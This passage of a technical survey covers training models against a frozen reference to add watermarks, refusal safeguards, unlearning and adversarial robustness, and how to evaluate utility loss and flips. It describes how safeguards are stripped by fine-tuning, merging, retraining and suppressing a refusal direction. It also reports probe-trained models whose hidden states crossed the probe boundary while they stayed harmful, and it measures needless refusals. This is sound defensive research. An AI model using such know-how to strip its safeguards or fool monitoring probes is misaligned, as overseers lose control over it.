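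MarkTune lasted longer in its own tests. It detected 89.2% of texts after 300 steps of similar fine-tuning and 73.0% after 1,500. These figures are not directly comparable with OpenStamp's, because MarkTune's texts were 200 tokens long and those of Shekhar and colleagues were only 64. The initial noise seems to make the watermark more durable. When *MarkTune* skipped it and used reinforcement learning alone, detection started at 95.2% but fell to 49.6% after 1,500 steps. Compression hurt MarkTune more than it hurt OpenStamp, lowering detection to 75.4% when the weights were stored as 8-bit integers.

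The French fingerprint's perfect record is partly due to its test, which pools a thousand replies, so it doesn't show that the watermark fades more slowly. Suppose fine-tuning reduces the green share to 27%. In one text of 200 tokens, that gives z = 0.65, which is indistinguishable from chance. In 100,000 tokens, it gives z = 14.6. An owner with access to a suspicious model can collect as much text as the test needs, but someone with only a single suspicious article cannot. Confining the mark to French also helped. When Gloaguen and colleagues watermarked all of a model's text and then fine-tuned it on English or mathematics, French questions gave a weaker signal than with the French-only watermark, probably because the fine-tuning data overlapped more with the text that carried the mark.

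Merging, which combines the weights of two or more models, is another common way to lose a watermark. Averaging a marked model with the unmarked original moves it halfway back. To counter this, *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* uses the frozen original as a simulated attacker as well as a source of targets. At each training step, the program mixes the modified model's weights with the original's in a random proportion:

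$$\theta_M = \alpha\,\theta + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_0.$$

It then trains θ so that the mixture produces the watermark. This works like adversarial training for image models, but with merged weights instead of altered images. Before merging, the detection rate was 98.0%, compared with 98.7% for ordinary distillation, and perplexity was similar. After merging with one widely used technique, the detection rate was on average 25 percentage points higher than with ordinary distillation, and up to 51 points higher. The training simulated only mixtures with the original model, but detection also improved for merges between fine-tuned models and for other merging techniques.

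## Strengthening safeguards in language models

A safeguard is more like the French fingerprint than like a watermark on all text, because it should change only how a model answers dangerous requests. The original model is therefore a natural reference for all other requests. Attackers try to get past safeguards by manipulating the input or, when a developer has published the weights, by altering the model itself.

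Several of the methods below match *hidden states* instead of output probabilities. Hidden states are the lists of numbers that each layer of the network passes to the next.

### Circuit breakers

Ordinary refusal training teaches a model to turn down a harmful request, but the model can still write the harmful answer if the refusal fails. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, tried to disrupt the harmful answer itself. They ran the modified model and a frozen copy of the original on two sets of text, one harmful and one ordinary. Write h for the hidden states, x_s for a harmful text and x_r for a text from the ordinary, or *retained*, set. The two losses are

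$$L_{\text{break}} = \max\big(0,\ \cos(h_\theta(x_s),\, h_{\theta_0}(x_s))\big), \qquad L_{\text{retain}} = \big\|h_\theta(x_r) - h_{\theta_0}(x_r)\big\|_2 .$$

The property loss moves the trained model's hidden states away from the frozen model's on harmful text, while the matching loss keeps them close on ordinary text. The cosine between two hidden states is 1 when they point the same way, 0.5 when they are 60 degrees apart and 0 at a right angle, where the property loss stops moving them apart. The later layers learned to continue harmful text from the original hidden states, so they can make little use of states at right angles to those. Under attack, the trained model often starts a harmful answer and then lapses into nonsense.

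The weights of the two losses change during training. At step t of T, the total loss is

$$L = \alpha\Big(1-\frac{t}{2T}\Big)L_{\text{break}} + \alpha\,\frac{t}{2T}\,L_{\text{retain}} .$$

Zou and colleagues trained for 150 steps. The ratio of the matching weight to the property weight, which corresponds to λ, rose from about 0.003 at the first step to a third halfway through and 1 at the end. This lets the model change its hidden states on harmful text first and repair the side effects later. They trained only a small add-on to the first 21 layers, which took 20 minutes on one graphics processor.

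The table shows the results. The last column averages ten tests, one with plain harmful requests and nine with attacks.

| Model | Conversation score (out of 10) | General benchmarks (%) | Harmful requests answered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, original | 7.60 | 65.4 | 76.7 |
| Mistral 7B, circuit breakers | 7.53 | 65.4 | 9.8 |
| Mistral 7B, adversarial training | 6.00 | 61.2 | 31.7 |
| Llama 3 8B, original | 8.05 | 68.8 | 38.1 |
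| Llama 3 8B, circuit breakers | 8.00 | 68.3 | 3.8 |

Circuit breakers lowered performance very little on these measures. The adversarially trained model did worse on all three, though it started from a different version of Mistral, so the comparison is not exact. The averages do not show a small loss on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the sensible end to a short passage, where Mistral's score fell from 84.8% to 82.6% and Llama's from 78.6% to 76.8%. Llama also refused more harmless requests than before.

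A developer can get much of this protection without changing the weights. Zou and colleagues trained a small classifier to read the original model's hidden states and stop the answer when those states looked harmful. They set it to interrupt about as many harmless requests as the circuit breakers did. Across five tests on Llama, harmful answers averaged 6.8% with the classifier, 3.1% with circuit breakers and 32.6% for the original model. The classifier does not change the answers it lets through, so there is no forgetting to prevent. However, the simulated attacks were not designed to evade it, and anyone who downloads a published model can leave it out.

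### Refusals in the retained set

Llama already refused most harmful requests, so its hidden states on those requests may not be the ones that produce harmful text. This complicated the choice of data for both losses. Zou and colleagues therefore added harmful answers with the requests removed, which lowered the average rate of harmful answers across six tests from 5.8% to 2.5%.

They also included refusals of harmful requests in the retained set, to preserve Llama's existing refusals. Leaving these refusals out reduced harmful answers further, from 2.5% to 0.6%, but also lowered the conversation score. The two losses probably conflict here. A refusal and a harmful answer can follow the same request, so their hidden states are likely to have a lot in common. Retaining the refusals limits how far the property loss can change that shared part. Without them, the change can spread more widely,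 which strengthens the safeguard but damages ordinary conversation.

Leaving data out of the retained set can therefore look like an improvement in security. A developer who measured only harmful answers would have chosen the version that was worse at conversation.

### Unlearning hazardous knowledge

Circuit breakers grew out of RMU, the unlearning method whose damage to nearby topics came up earlier. It too uses the frozen model's hidden states as the target for its retain set. On the text to forget, it moves the hidden states toward a fixed random direction u, with a large multiplier c:

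$$L_{\text{forget}} = \big\|h_\theta(x_s) - c\,u\big\|_2 .$$

RMU requires a larger change to the hidden states than circuit breaking does. Suppose a hidden state has length 10. If circuit breaking turns it through a right angle without changing its length, it moves by 14.1. If RMU sends it to a fixed target of length 50 at right angles to it, it moves by 51. Circuit breaking also allows many directions, while RMU allows only one. In practice the difference in distance may be smaller, because circuit breaking does not control the length of the hidden states, and Zou and colleagues saw it grow sharply on harmful text.

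They also tried RMU's loss in place of their own. With it, Mistral gave fewer harmful answers (2.8% rather than 7.0%) but had a lower conversation score (7.1 rather than 7.5). Training did not converge on Llama.

In both methods, the frozen model is a reference for what to keep, but it provides no example of successful forgetting. *Reference-Guided Unlearning* (March 2026) uses held-out data to guide the forgetting itself. Such data can show how a model behaves on material it never learned, which is a more meaningful target than a random direction.

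### Simulated retraining

Someone who has a model's weights can train it again on the material it was supposed to forget. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, tried to prevent this with a method called TAR. Like the watermark trained on simulated merges, TAR applies its property loss to an altered copy of the model:

$$L = \lambda_{\text{TR}}\ \mathbb{E}\big[L_{\text{TR}}(\text{retrained copy of }\theta)\big] + \lambda_{\text{retain}}\ \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[L_{\text{next token}}(\theta;x) + \big\|h_\theta(x)-h_{\text{ref}}(x)\big\|_2^2\Big].$$

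1. The developer first applies an ordinary unlearning method, which a little retraining can reverse.
2. At each training step, the program copies the model and retrains the copy for 64 steps, usually on hazardous text.
3. At several points along the way, it measures the copy's predictions on other hazardous text. The property loss L_TR is low when these predictions are close to random guessing.
4. It works out how the retrained weights should change to lower this loss, and applies that change to the model as it was *before* retraining. This is an approximation, since tracing the effect of each weight through all 64 steps would take too much computation.
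5. It adds the retain loss, which combines next-token training on ordinary text with matching the reference model's hidden states, and updates the model.

The choice of property loss in step 3 matters. Tamirisa and colleagues first rewarded high prediction error in the retrained copy. The model learned to produce a large error at the start of retraining, but the error soon fell again. When they rewarded uncertainty instead, the model eventually learned to prevent the copy from recovering at any point in the 64 steps of retraining.

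TAR was tested on Llama 3 8B in three subjects. The hazardous-knowledge questions test expert knowledge related to dangerous instructions, but don't ask for the instructions themselves. Guessing would score 25%. The last column shows the average over 24 to 26 attempts to retrain the model, most of them 500 steps long.

| Subject and model | General knowledge (%) | Hazardous knowledge (%) | Hazardous knowledge after retraining (%) |
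|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, original | 67.3 | 70.5 | 70.5 |
| Biology, RMU | 65.8 | 31.2 | 64.9 |
| Biology, TAR | 54.7 | 28.1 | 35.2 |
| Chemistry, original | 68.2 | 47.8 | 47.8 |
| Chemistry, RMU | 67.6 | 27.5 | 46.0 |
| Chemistry, TAR | 56.5 | 28.4 | 27.1 |
| Cybersecurity, original | 68.2 | 46.4 | 46.4 |
| Cybersecurity, RMU | 66.8 | 29.5 | 42.2 |
| Cybersecurity, TAR | 60.7 | 23.6 | 28.6 |

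RMU lowered general knowledge scores by at most 1.5 points, but retraining brought back most of what it had removed. TAR's effect lasted much longer under retraining, but it lowered the scores by an average of 10.6 points.

### Where TAR lost general knowledge

In biology, more than half of the loss in general knowledge came from the first stage, the initial unlearning method, which lowered the score from 67.3% to 59.7%. Training against simulated retraining then lowered it to 54.7%. The initial method protected ordinary text only with next-token training. RMU, which matches a frozen model's hidden states, reached a similar level of forgetting with a loss of 1.5 points. Starting from RMU might have saved several points, although the two methods also differ in other ways.

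The choice of reference model could also have contributed. The formula in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards* uses the model from the end of the first stage as the reference, while the pseudocode uses the original model. If the training program followed the formula, the matching term helped preserve the damage from the first stage.

The weights of the losses explain much of the rest. Tamirisa and colleagues kept the retain weight at 1 and compared two values of the property weight for biology:

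| Property weight | General knowledge (%) | Hazardous knowledge after retraining (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62.5 | 39.9 |
| 4 | 54.7 | 35.2 |

With the lower weight, the second stage restored some of the general knowledge the model had lost in the first. Raising the weight reduced general knowledge by 7.8 points and the amount of hazardous knowledge recovered by only 4.7. Many developers would prefer the lower weight, though two values are too few to map the full trade-off.

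The TAR models could still be fine-tuned on harmless data. After two passes through economics texts, the biology version improved from 59.7% to 64.7% on economics questions, while its hazardous knowledge score rose only from 28.1% to 30.1%. The chemistry version improved from 58.6% to 62.8%, with no rise in hazardous knowledge. But when retraining on hazardous text failed to restore hazardous knowledge, it also left general knowledge low. An honest user whose data happened to include such text, such as a biology laboratory, could therefore end up with a poor model. The economics test does not cover this risk.

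After releasing the first version, Tamirisa and colleagues found that a collection of ordinary conversations in their retained data contained a lot of the material they wanted the model to forget. The retain loss had therefore preserved some of the hazardous knowledge, which certain inputs could still bring out. They cleaned the data and trained again with the same settings, which removed the weakness.

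TAR was less successful at protecting refusals. The conversation score fell from 8.1 to 6.3. After retraining on harmful conversations, the TAR model answered 63.9% of harmful test requests, compared with 72.5% for the original Llama. Before retraining, however, it answered 31.4%, about twice the original's 14.7%, so a company that never publishes its weights would be worse off with the TAR model.

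All of these methods did worse in later tests. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Tseng and colleagues (2026) tested 21 published models, including versions with circuit breakers and TAR, and found that every one could lose its safeguards while keeping at least 90% of its score on a broad knowledge test.

### Several independent routes to refusal

In many language models, refusal depends heavily on a single direction in the hidden states, and suppressing that direction makes the model comply with harmful requests. Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, train a model to refuse in several independent ways. In each of ten rounds, they find the direction that currently matters most for refusal, remove it and those found in earlier rounds from the hidden states on harmful requests, and train the model to refuse without them.

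On harmless requests the program removes nothing. It adds the forward KL divergence from the frozen original, summed over the tokens of an answer that the original wrote:

$$L = L_{\text{refuse}} + \lambda \sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\theta_0}(\cdot\mid x, y_{<t})\ \big\|\ p_\theta(\cdot\mid x, y_{<t})\big).$$

This is nearly the basic form of the two-part objective. The property loss covers 5,000 harmful requests, and the matching loss covers 4,700 harmless ones, including 200 that sound dangerous. The results below are for λ = 1, with harmful answers averaged over six kinds of attack.

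| Model | Harmful answers, before and after (%) | General benchmarks, before and after (%) | Conversation score, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 14.2, 1.0 | 58.5, 57.9 | 6.0, 5.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 10.9, 0.5 | 61.2, 61.0 | 6.4, 6.1 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 40.9, 1.1 | 61.2, 60.3 | 6.8, 6.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 47.5, 4.6 | 67.5, 67.1 | 6.8, 6.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 28.5, 1.1 | 68.4, 68.0 | 7.0, 7.1 |

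Coalson and Hong then varied λ from 0 to 2 on the smaller Gemma model. Without the matching loss, the model answered only 40.8% of harmless requests. At λ = 2 it answered 94.5%, while harmful answers rose from 0.1% to 1.8%. Most of the change came between 0 and 1, so they chose λ = 1.

Without the matching loss, the model kept its knowledge but refused more than half of its legitimate users' requests. Accuracy on the general benchmarks rose only from 60.0% at λ = 0 to 60.5% at λ = 2 in the sweep, so a developer who looked only at those benchmarks would have concluded that the matching loss was almost useless.

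The original Llama 2 needlessly refused many harmless requests that sounded dangerous, and matching it would have reinforced this behavior. Coalson and Hong therefore replaced the KL term for this model with ordinary training on sample answers, and took the answers to dangerous-sounding requests from Llama 3. In early trials, this led to far fewer needless refusals than matching did, with similar protection. Even so, the share of harmless but dangerous-sounding requests that Llama 2 answered fell from 72% to 46%.

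For the other models, the model being trained generated both the refusals and the harmless answers. On Gemma, replacing these with texts from other sources led to more harmful answers and more needless refusals. This supports the earlier suggestion to write refusals in the model's own style, though the experiment also changed the harmless answers. Limiting the weight changes also helped. When Coalson and Hong trained only a small add-on to the larger Gemma model, the model answered 94.4% of harmless requests instead of 86.1%, with almost the same protection.

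### Training against a probe

A *probe* is a small classifier that reads a property, such as harmfulness, from a model's hidden states. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) uses probes as the property loss. The modified model writes answers, the probes score the model's hidden states, and training moves those states to the harmless side of each probe's boundary. The matching loss is a forward KL penalty toward the starting model, measured on ordinary instructions.

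The researchers started from two models with little or no safeguard, Mistral 7B and a copy of Llama 3 8B from which they had removed the refusals. The reference model would therefore answer harmful requests, but the matching loss never compared the fine-tuned model with it on such requests.

With fixed probes, the property loss fell to zero, but the harmfulness of the answers stayed above 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. All the hidden states had shifted across the probes' boundary together, so the probes detected no harm even though the model behaved much as before. The researchers then updated the probes after every training step. With sixteen probes, harmfulness fell from 0.76 to 0.05 on Llama and from 0.73 to 0.01 on Mistral.

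For these figures, the researchers considered only checkpoints that kept at least 95% of the starting model's utility, and chose among them for low harmfulness. They defined utility as the average of three relative scores, for general knowledge, school mathematics and following instructions. The Llama checkpoint passed easily, although its score for following instructions fell from 0.58 to 0.51 while its mathematics score rose from 0.50 to 0.56. Each of those two tests had only 100 questions, so some of the change is probably noise. Even so, a separate minimum for each ability would have given better protection than a minimum for the average.

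The trained models hardly ever refused outright. When asked how to make a bomb, the Llama model gave a recipe for a "bomb dish" with chicken. Many other answers were broken text. The property loss penalises harmful hidden states without giving an example of a good reply, and the matching loss covers only ordinary requests, so neither teaches the model to refuse politely.

### Does staying close to the original make a safeguard shallow?

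Fine-tuning on 400 harmless, ordinary conversations removed the safeguards from all four probe-trained Llama checkpoints that the researchers tested. Harmfulness rose from 0.09 to 0.83 in the model trained against sixteen continuously updated probes. In the official Llama 3 8B, which had ordinary safety training, it rose only from 0.11 to 0.12.

One possible explanation is that the KL penalty kept the models so close to their starting point that a small change was enough to return them to it. Nasery and colleagues' results give this some support, since their fingerprints survived fine-tuning less often when training kept the model close to the original. A matching loss could likewise stop the property loss from building a wide margin of safety.

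There is also a theoretical reason to expect the opposite, that closely matching the original model on harmless text would make the safeguard harder for harmless fine-tuning to undo. If the weights could move in a straight line from the original model to the safeguarded one without changing any output on harmless text, the training loss on that text would be constant along the line, so its gradient would have no component pointing back toward the original. The argument covers only the first update, because later ones can change other weights that the safeguard depends on. It also requires the new data to resemble the clean data.

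The TAR experiments suggest that moving a model further from the original is not enough to make a safeguard last. The initial unlearning method for biology lowered general knowledge by 7.6 points, about five times as much as RMU did, yet hazardous knowledge still returned to 61.6% after retraining, compared with 64.9% for RMU. The full TAR method resisted retraining much better, although its retain loss also kept hidden states close to those of a reference model. The main difference was that TAR's property loss trained directly for durability, while the other methods trained only for good behaviour in the model before it was altered.

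A safeguard can also resist one kind of change and fail under another. Harmless fine-tuning ruined the safeguards of four probe-trained Llama models, yet three of them had resisted a standard procedure for deleting refusals, probably because they did not rely on refusals. That procedure raised the official Llama's harmfulness from 0.09 to 0.76, but the sixteen-probe model's only from 0.13 to 0.17. The fourth model, trained against a single probe, resisted less, rising from 0.20 to 0.42. When a fifth of the fine-tuning conversations were harmful, the official Llama became more harmful than the sixteen-probe model (0.86 versus 0.66), reversing their ranking after harmless fine-tuning. Calling a safeguard "shallow" is therefore too vague without specifying which kind of change removes it.

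Several other causes could explain the loss after harmless fine-tuning:

- The researchers suggest that their safeguard was a small add-on to a model without refusals, and that further training overrode it. They did not test this.
- The starting model had once refused harmful requests and then lost that ability. It may return to compliance more easily than a model that still has its original safety training.
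- The probes taught no definite reply to a harmful request, so 400 examples of helpful answers may have filled the gap.
- Harmless data can weaken safeguards by themselves. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, report this for models with ordinary instruction training, so it does not take a KL penalty to produce the effect.

The comparison with the official Llama cannot separate these causes, because the two kinds of model differ in the first three respects as well as in the penalty. A better experiment would be to train the same starting model against the same probes with several values of λ, including zero, then pick checkpoints that are equally safe and give them all the same harmless fine-tuning. If the safeguard lasted longer at lower values of λ, closeness to the original would be at least part of the cause. If it disappeared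 equally quickly at every value, something else would be the cause.

Further runs could change one factor at a time. Training all the weights instead of an add-on would test the researchers' explanation. Teaching the same starting model to refuse from written examples would show whether the lack of a definite reply matters. The checkpoints should not have to keep 95% of their utility, because that rule favours models close to the original and could hide the difference the experiment is meant to detect.

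## Checking that both utility and the property hold

A low final matching loss shows only that the two models agree, on average, on the clean data. The developer still has to test both the modified model's utility and its security property, because a good result on one is weak evidence of a good result on the other. *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* compared ten ways of making CLIP robust. FARE stayed closest to the original's output probabilities on clean images, with a KL divergence of 0.43, but under attack it kept only 39.7% of the original's correct answers. The method from *AGFT* (2026), which trains on softened probabilities from the frozen CLIP, differed most from the original on clean images, with a divergence of 1.17, but kept 45.0% under attack.

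### An acceptance procedure

1. Before training, write down the largest acceptable loss of utility for each important kind of task, and the weakest acceptable result for the property under a named test.
2. Set aside test data that play no part in training, matching or the choice of λ. Take some of them from sources unlike the clean data.
3. Give the original and the modified model the same questions with the same settings, and compare their answers one by one.
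4. Repeat the comparison within each domain for which step 1 set a limit.
5. Test the property with several strong attacks, and count an input as a failure if any of them succeeds.
6. Run the same tests on the model in the form people will actually use, and again after the changes that others are likely to make to it.

Utility and security need separate, firm limits. If a developer combines them into one score, a large gain in robustness can outweigh the collapse of an ability that users need.

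### Test data from outside the training

Xing and colleagues illustrate why step 2 includes unfamiliar sources. They trained PMG-AFT on attacked ImageNet photographs. Its accuracy on unaltered ImageNet photographs was 61.74%, two points higher than the original CLIP's 59.75%. But average accuracy fell from 41.89% to 32.66% on four collections that show many of the same categories in other ways, such as sketches, artworks and objects at odd angles. A developer who tested only on ImageNet would have concluded that robustness didn't reduce accuracy. The robustness also carried over poorly. Under attack, PMG-AFT classified 39.42% of ImageNet photographs correctly, but only 9.61% of those in ObjectNet, which has unusual angles and backgrounds.

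A warning about language models comes from outside security. Senthil Kumar (2026), in *Circuit Condensation*, trained models so that a single behaviour, such as making a verb agree with its subject, would depend on far fewer internal connections. Each round removed some connections, then trained a small add-on to match the frozen original's output probabilities on prompts for that behaviour. The program kept the result only if the model's perplexity on 320 mixed prompts was at most 1.05 times the original's. (Perplexity here measures how poorly the model itself predicts a fixed text.)

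Every accepted model passed this limit. Senthil Kumar then measured perplexity on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles that the program had never used. Perplexity was typically 9% higher than the original model's, and 1.7 times as high in the worst case. With four behaviours, eight models and three random seeds, 56% to 61% of the models from each seed would have failed the 1.05 limit on this text. Accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, typically fell by five to seven points.

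The mixed prompts were a poor sample of ordinary text. Half of them resembled two of the four behaviours under training, a quarter were school mathematics problems, and only an eighth were general prose. The program also checked its results about 32 times in a typical run, so it could keep removing connections until a model only just passed. The matching loss covered no general text, so training did not directly preserve the model's predictions on Wikipedia. The final test therefore needs text from other sources.

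### Comparing the models answer by answer

Subtracting one model's accuracy from another's, the standard way to compare them, can miss many changes in individual answers. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) showed this for compression, which, like the matching loss, aims for a model that behaves as the original did. Six compression methods changed accuracy by at most about two percentage points on seven tests. But all except the most careful method changed many answers from right to wrong or from wrong to right, up to 13.6% of them. The paper calls these changes *flips*.

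Gains and losses nearly cancel, even though a four-choice question has three wrong options and only one right one, because a model's wrong answers change more easily than its right ones. Models give their top answer a smaller lead over its nearest rival when they are wrong, and this lead is the same margin that determined how much KL divergence an answer could withstand. When Dutta and colleagues compressed Llama 2 70B to four bits per weight, 5.0% of its right answers on MMLU changed, compared with 13.2% of its wrong ones. If such a model starts with 600 right answers out of 1,000, it loses 30 of them. About 53 of the 400 wrong answers also change, and if between a third and a half of those become right, the model gains 18 to 26.

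Suppose a developer tests a modified model on 1,000 questions, about 70% of which the original model answered correctly. Forty answers change from right to wrong, and 30 change from wrong to right. Accuracy falls by one percentage point, although 7% of the answers are graded differently.

To judge whether the fall is real, the developer needs its *standard error*, the typical size of the error that comes from having tested only a sample of questions. Score each question −1 if the modified model lost it, +1 if it gained it and 0 if the verdict stayed the same. The average is −0.01, and the standard error is

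$$\sqrt{\frac{0.07 - 0.01^2}{1000}} \approx 0.0084,$$

or 0.84 percentage points. If the developer ignored the pairing and treated the two runs as independent samples at 70% accuracy, the standard error would be √(2 × 0.7 × 0.3 / 1000), or 2.05 points. The paired figure is smaller because the 930 questions with the same verdict add no noise to the difference.

The 95% range extends about two standard errors either way, so the true change probably lies between a loss of 2.6 points and a gain of 0.6. The developer can't conclude that accuracy fell, since a coin tossed 70 times gives a split at least as uneven as 40 to 30 more than a quarter of the time. But the range also includes losses of up to 2.6 points, so the developer can't conclude that accuracy held either.

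Whether the model passes depends on the limit set in step 1. With 95% confidence, the loss is less than 2.4 points (1 + 1.645 × 0.84), which satisfies a limit of three points but not a limit of two. Treating the runs as independent would give a bound of 4.4 points, and the model would fail both limits. Senthil Kumar also applied the accuracy limit to the pessimistic end of the estimate. If the rates of change stayed the same, a test of about 1,900 questions would be enough for the model to pass the two-point limit.

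Breaking the results down by domain can change the conclusion. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 questions concern contracts, and these include 25 of the 40 losses but only 3 of the 30 gains. Accuracy on contracts has then fallen by 22 points, with a standard error of 4.8, which is far too large a fall to be chance. Accuracy on the other 900 questions has risen by 1.3 points. A developer who checks twenty domains should expect about one of them to look significant by luck, so a surprising loss needs a second test on new questions, although a loss this large would probably appear again.

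The 70 changed verdicts also need a baseline, because two runs of the *same* model can disagree when a change in software or batch size alters how numbers are rounded. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) describes a study by Blagojevich and Sunderland that reports only the flips beyond the number that such changes cause. If two runs of the original model disagree on 2% of verdicts, fine-tuning accounts for roughly five of the seven percentage points.

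*Sirius-Tiamat* also cites Almeida Felicio's finding that, in 19 compressed language models, the share of flips was close to the average total variation distance from the original. If the same held for security fine-tuning, a developer could estimate the number of changed answers from recorded probabilities, without knowing the correct answers. Nobody seems to have tested this, and fine-tuning may change a model less evenly than rounding its weights does.

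A flip is a warning and not necessarily a harm, since 30 of the 70 in the example are improvements.

### What each measure of utility can miss

| Measure | What it detects | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark average | A broad loss of knowledge or skill | A loss in one domain, such as the fingerprinted 1B model's lower coding score |
| Changed verdicts | Instability behind a steady average | Changes from one wrong answer to another |
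| KL divergence per token | Drift, before any answer changes | Whether the drift makes answers worse |
| Perplexity | Poorer prediction of ordinary text | Changes that cancel out between tokens |
| Quality of long answers | Ignored instructions, rambling, mistakes that build up | Small losses, because the scores are noisy |
| Needless refusals | Harmless requests that the model now turns down | Mistakes in the answers it still gives |

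Dutta and colleagues did not count changes from one wrong answer to another, because users may care less about them. Counting these changes would have raised the number of flips on MMLU by 43%. At that rate, the 70 changed verdicts in the example would mean about 100 changed answers in total.

Perplexity can stay the same for much the same reason as accuracy. Suppose the original model gives each of two tokens in a text a probability of 0.5, and the modified model gives them 0.8 and 0.3125. The product is 0.25 both times, so both models have a perplexity of 2, although the predictions have changed a lot. Dutta and colleagues found that compression changed the log-probabilities of tokens in roughly this way, as if by adding noise in both directions. They recommend reporting KL divergence alongside perplexity, because KL differences cannot cancel.

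KL divergence ranked the compressed models almost exactly as flips did, with a rank correlation of 0.98 on MMLU. It is less reliable for comparing models trained by different methods. In the comparison of ten CLIP methods, the AGFT model had higher divergence on clean images than TeCoA's (1.17 versus 0.87), but also higher clean accuracy (56.4% versus 49.2%). Training on softened probabilities may have changed the model's confidence more than its choice of answer. High divergence is therefore a reason to check a model's answers, but not enough on its own to reject the model.

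Long answers can get worse while multiple-choice scores stay the same. Dutta and colleagues used MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part conversations that GPT-4 graded out of ten. Llama 2 70B scored 7.43 before compression to four bits and 7.02 after, although its MMLU accuracy changed by less than one point. But the grades are noisy. The 13B model's score rose from 6.52 to 6.81 after the same compression, which Dutta and colleagues attributed to errors by the grader, and the 70B model's fall of 0.41 is not much larger than that rise of 0.29.

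Reading the answers gave better evidence. When asked to begin a story with a given sentence, the four-bit model left the sentence out. On a question about a slowing satellite, only the uncompressed model gave the answer Dutta and colleagues marked as correct. They found similar problems in about 30 answers, but acknowledge that their judgement was subjective. The comparison would be fairer if graders saw both answers in random order, without knowing which model wrote which.

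Multiple-choice tests often cannot detect needless refusals. The test program usually records only which of the letters A to D the model rates most likely, so a model that would refuse the question in conversation still scores normally. This probably explains why Coalson and Hong's model kept its benchmark scores while refusing more than half of harmless requests. The developer should send both models the same complete requests and compare their refusals on each one, as with right and wrong answers. The set should include both ordinary requests and harmless ones that sound dangerous, and partial refusals should count.

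### Testing the property

A failed attack shows only that one search found nothing, and an attacker can try another. Every measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper limit on the true robust accuracy, and weak tests always make the model look safer than it is.

Projected gradient descent is especially prone to missing attacks because it follows the slope of the loss. If training leaves the loss almost flat or very jagged around each image, the slope no longer points toward a successful attack, even though one exists nearby. Researchers call this *gradient masking*. The full version of AutoAttack reduces this risk by running four different attacks, one of which uses no gradients, and counting an image as robust only if all four fail. Averaging the results instead could greatly overstate robustness, because two attacks that each succeed on 40% of images can together succeed on as many as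 80%.

TGA-ZSR, which uses the text of the correct label to guide CLIP's attention, shows how much results can depend on the choice of attack. All figures below are for attacks at 1/255. CW is another gradient-based attack, designed to raise a wrong answer's score above the right one's.

| Who tested it | PGD (%) | CW (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The method's own authors | 42.09 | 40.50 | 30.86 |
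| Xing and colleagues | 37.93 | 38.24 | 0.07 |
| *Textual Response-Aware Guidance* | – | – | 37.66 (two of its attacks) |

Xing and colleagues retrained the model on ImageNet with the released code. Against PGD and CW it was the most robust of the earlier methods they tested, but against AutoAttack it did no better than the original, undefended CLIP, which scored 0.05%.

The original results already gave reasons for caution. In *Text-Guided Attention is All You Need*, Yu, Zhang and Xu (2024) trained TGA-ZSR on TinyImageNet. It beat PMG-AFT by 9.58 points under PGD but by only 0.08 points under AutoAttack, and they acknowledge that the improvement against such attacks is limited. The two results also come from different models, because the loss that compares the trained and frozen models' attention on clean images had a weight of 0.05 for the PGD and CW tests but 0.009 for AutoAttack. They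 therefore gave no AutoAttack result for the model that scored 42.09%.

Adding that matching loss raised clean accuracy by 6.5 points and robust accuracy under PGD by 10.3 points, although the loss never uses an attacked image. The robustness gain may be real, since a model that classifies more clean images correctly has more correct answers that can remain correct under attack. But gradient masking would produce the same result, so the same model should have been given a stronger test.

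*Textual Response-Aware Guidance* also retrained TGA-ZSR on ImageNet and measured 37.66%, so the 0.07% does not show that TGA-ZSR never works. But its test used only two of AutoAttack's attacks, with 20 steps each. *AGFT* also uses the name "AutoAttack" for a test with two of the attacks, so results labelled "AutoAttack" may come from different tests. The conflict could come from differences in training, in the weight of the matching loss or in the attacks, or from a fault in one of the test programs.

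Adversarial examples are easy to check, so publishing the altered images from the 0.07% test could settle the matter. Anyone could then confirm that no colour value had changed by more than 1/255 and that the model misclassified the images. Developers should routinely save such images. They can also check the attack program by running it with a radius of zero, which should reproduce the model's clean accuracy.

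The published score is a poor baseline until someone resolves the conflict. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Zero-Shot CLIP with Confidence-Aware Weighting* (2025) nevertheless compares its method with the figures Yu and colleagues published, without retesting the model.

The developer should also measure the property separately in each domain. In *Textual Response-Aware Guidance*, TGA-ZSR averaged 29.32% accuracy under attacks at 2/255, but only 0.78% on satellite photographs, far below the 10% expected from guessing. For a watermark, the developer should test short, reworded and predictable texts separately, and measure false alarms on the original model's text. For a safeguard, the tests should include attacks designed by people who know how it works.

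### Retesting after compression and fine-tuning

Many users run a compressed copy of a model, so the developer should test that copy too. The developer should compress the original model in the same way and compare the two compressed models, because compressing only the modified model would mix the effects of compression and security training. One four-bit compression method changed 8% to 16% of MMLU verdicts in models with no security training, more than the 7% in the earlier example. Comparing the modified model before and after compression shows whether the property survived. MarkTune's watermark only partly survived compression.

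If the weights are public, the developer should also fine-tune the modified model on a few harmless datasets and repeat the property test at several points during the training. The probe-trained Llama models would have failed only at this stage. The developer should fine-tune the original model in the same way as a control. If it learns the new task much better than the modified model does, the security training has made the model less able to learn from fine-tuning, a loss of utility that no test of the finished model would detect.

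### Tracing a failure to its cause

A loss of utility may come from ordinary training settings rather than from the property. *AGFT* retrained PMG-AFT with several learning rates. At the original rate, PMG-AFT had a clean accuracy of 53.87% and a robust accuracy of 41.54%. At one fifth of that rate, they were 59.23% and 41.66%. Lowering the learning rate therefore recovered more than five points of clean accuracy without reducing robustness or changing the reference model or the clean data. It makes sense to try a few learning rates before redesigning the losses.

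| Symptom | Likely cause | What to try |
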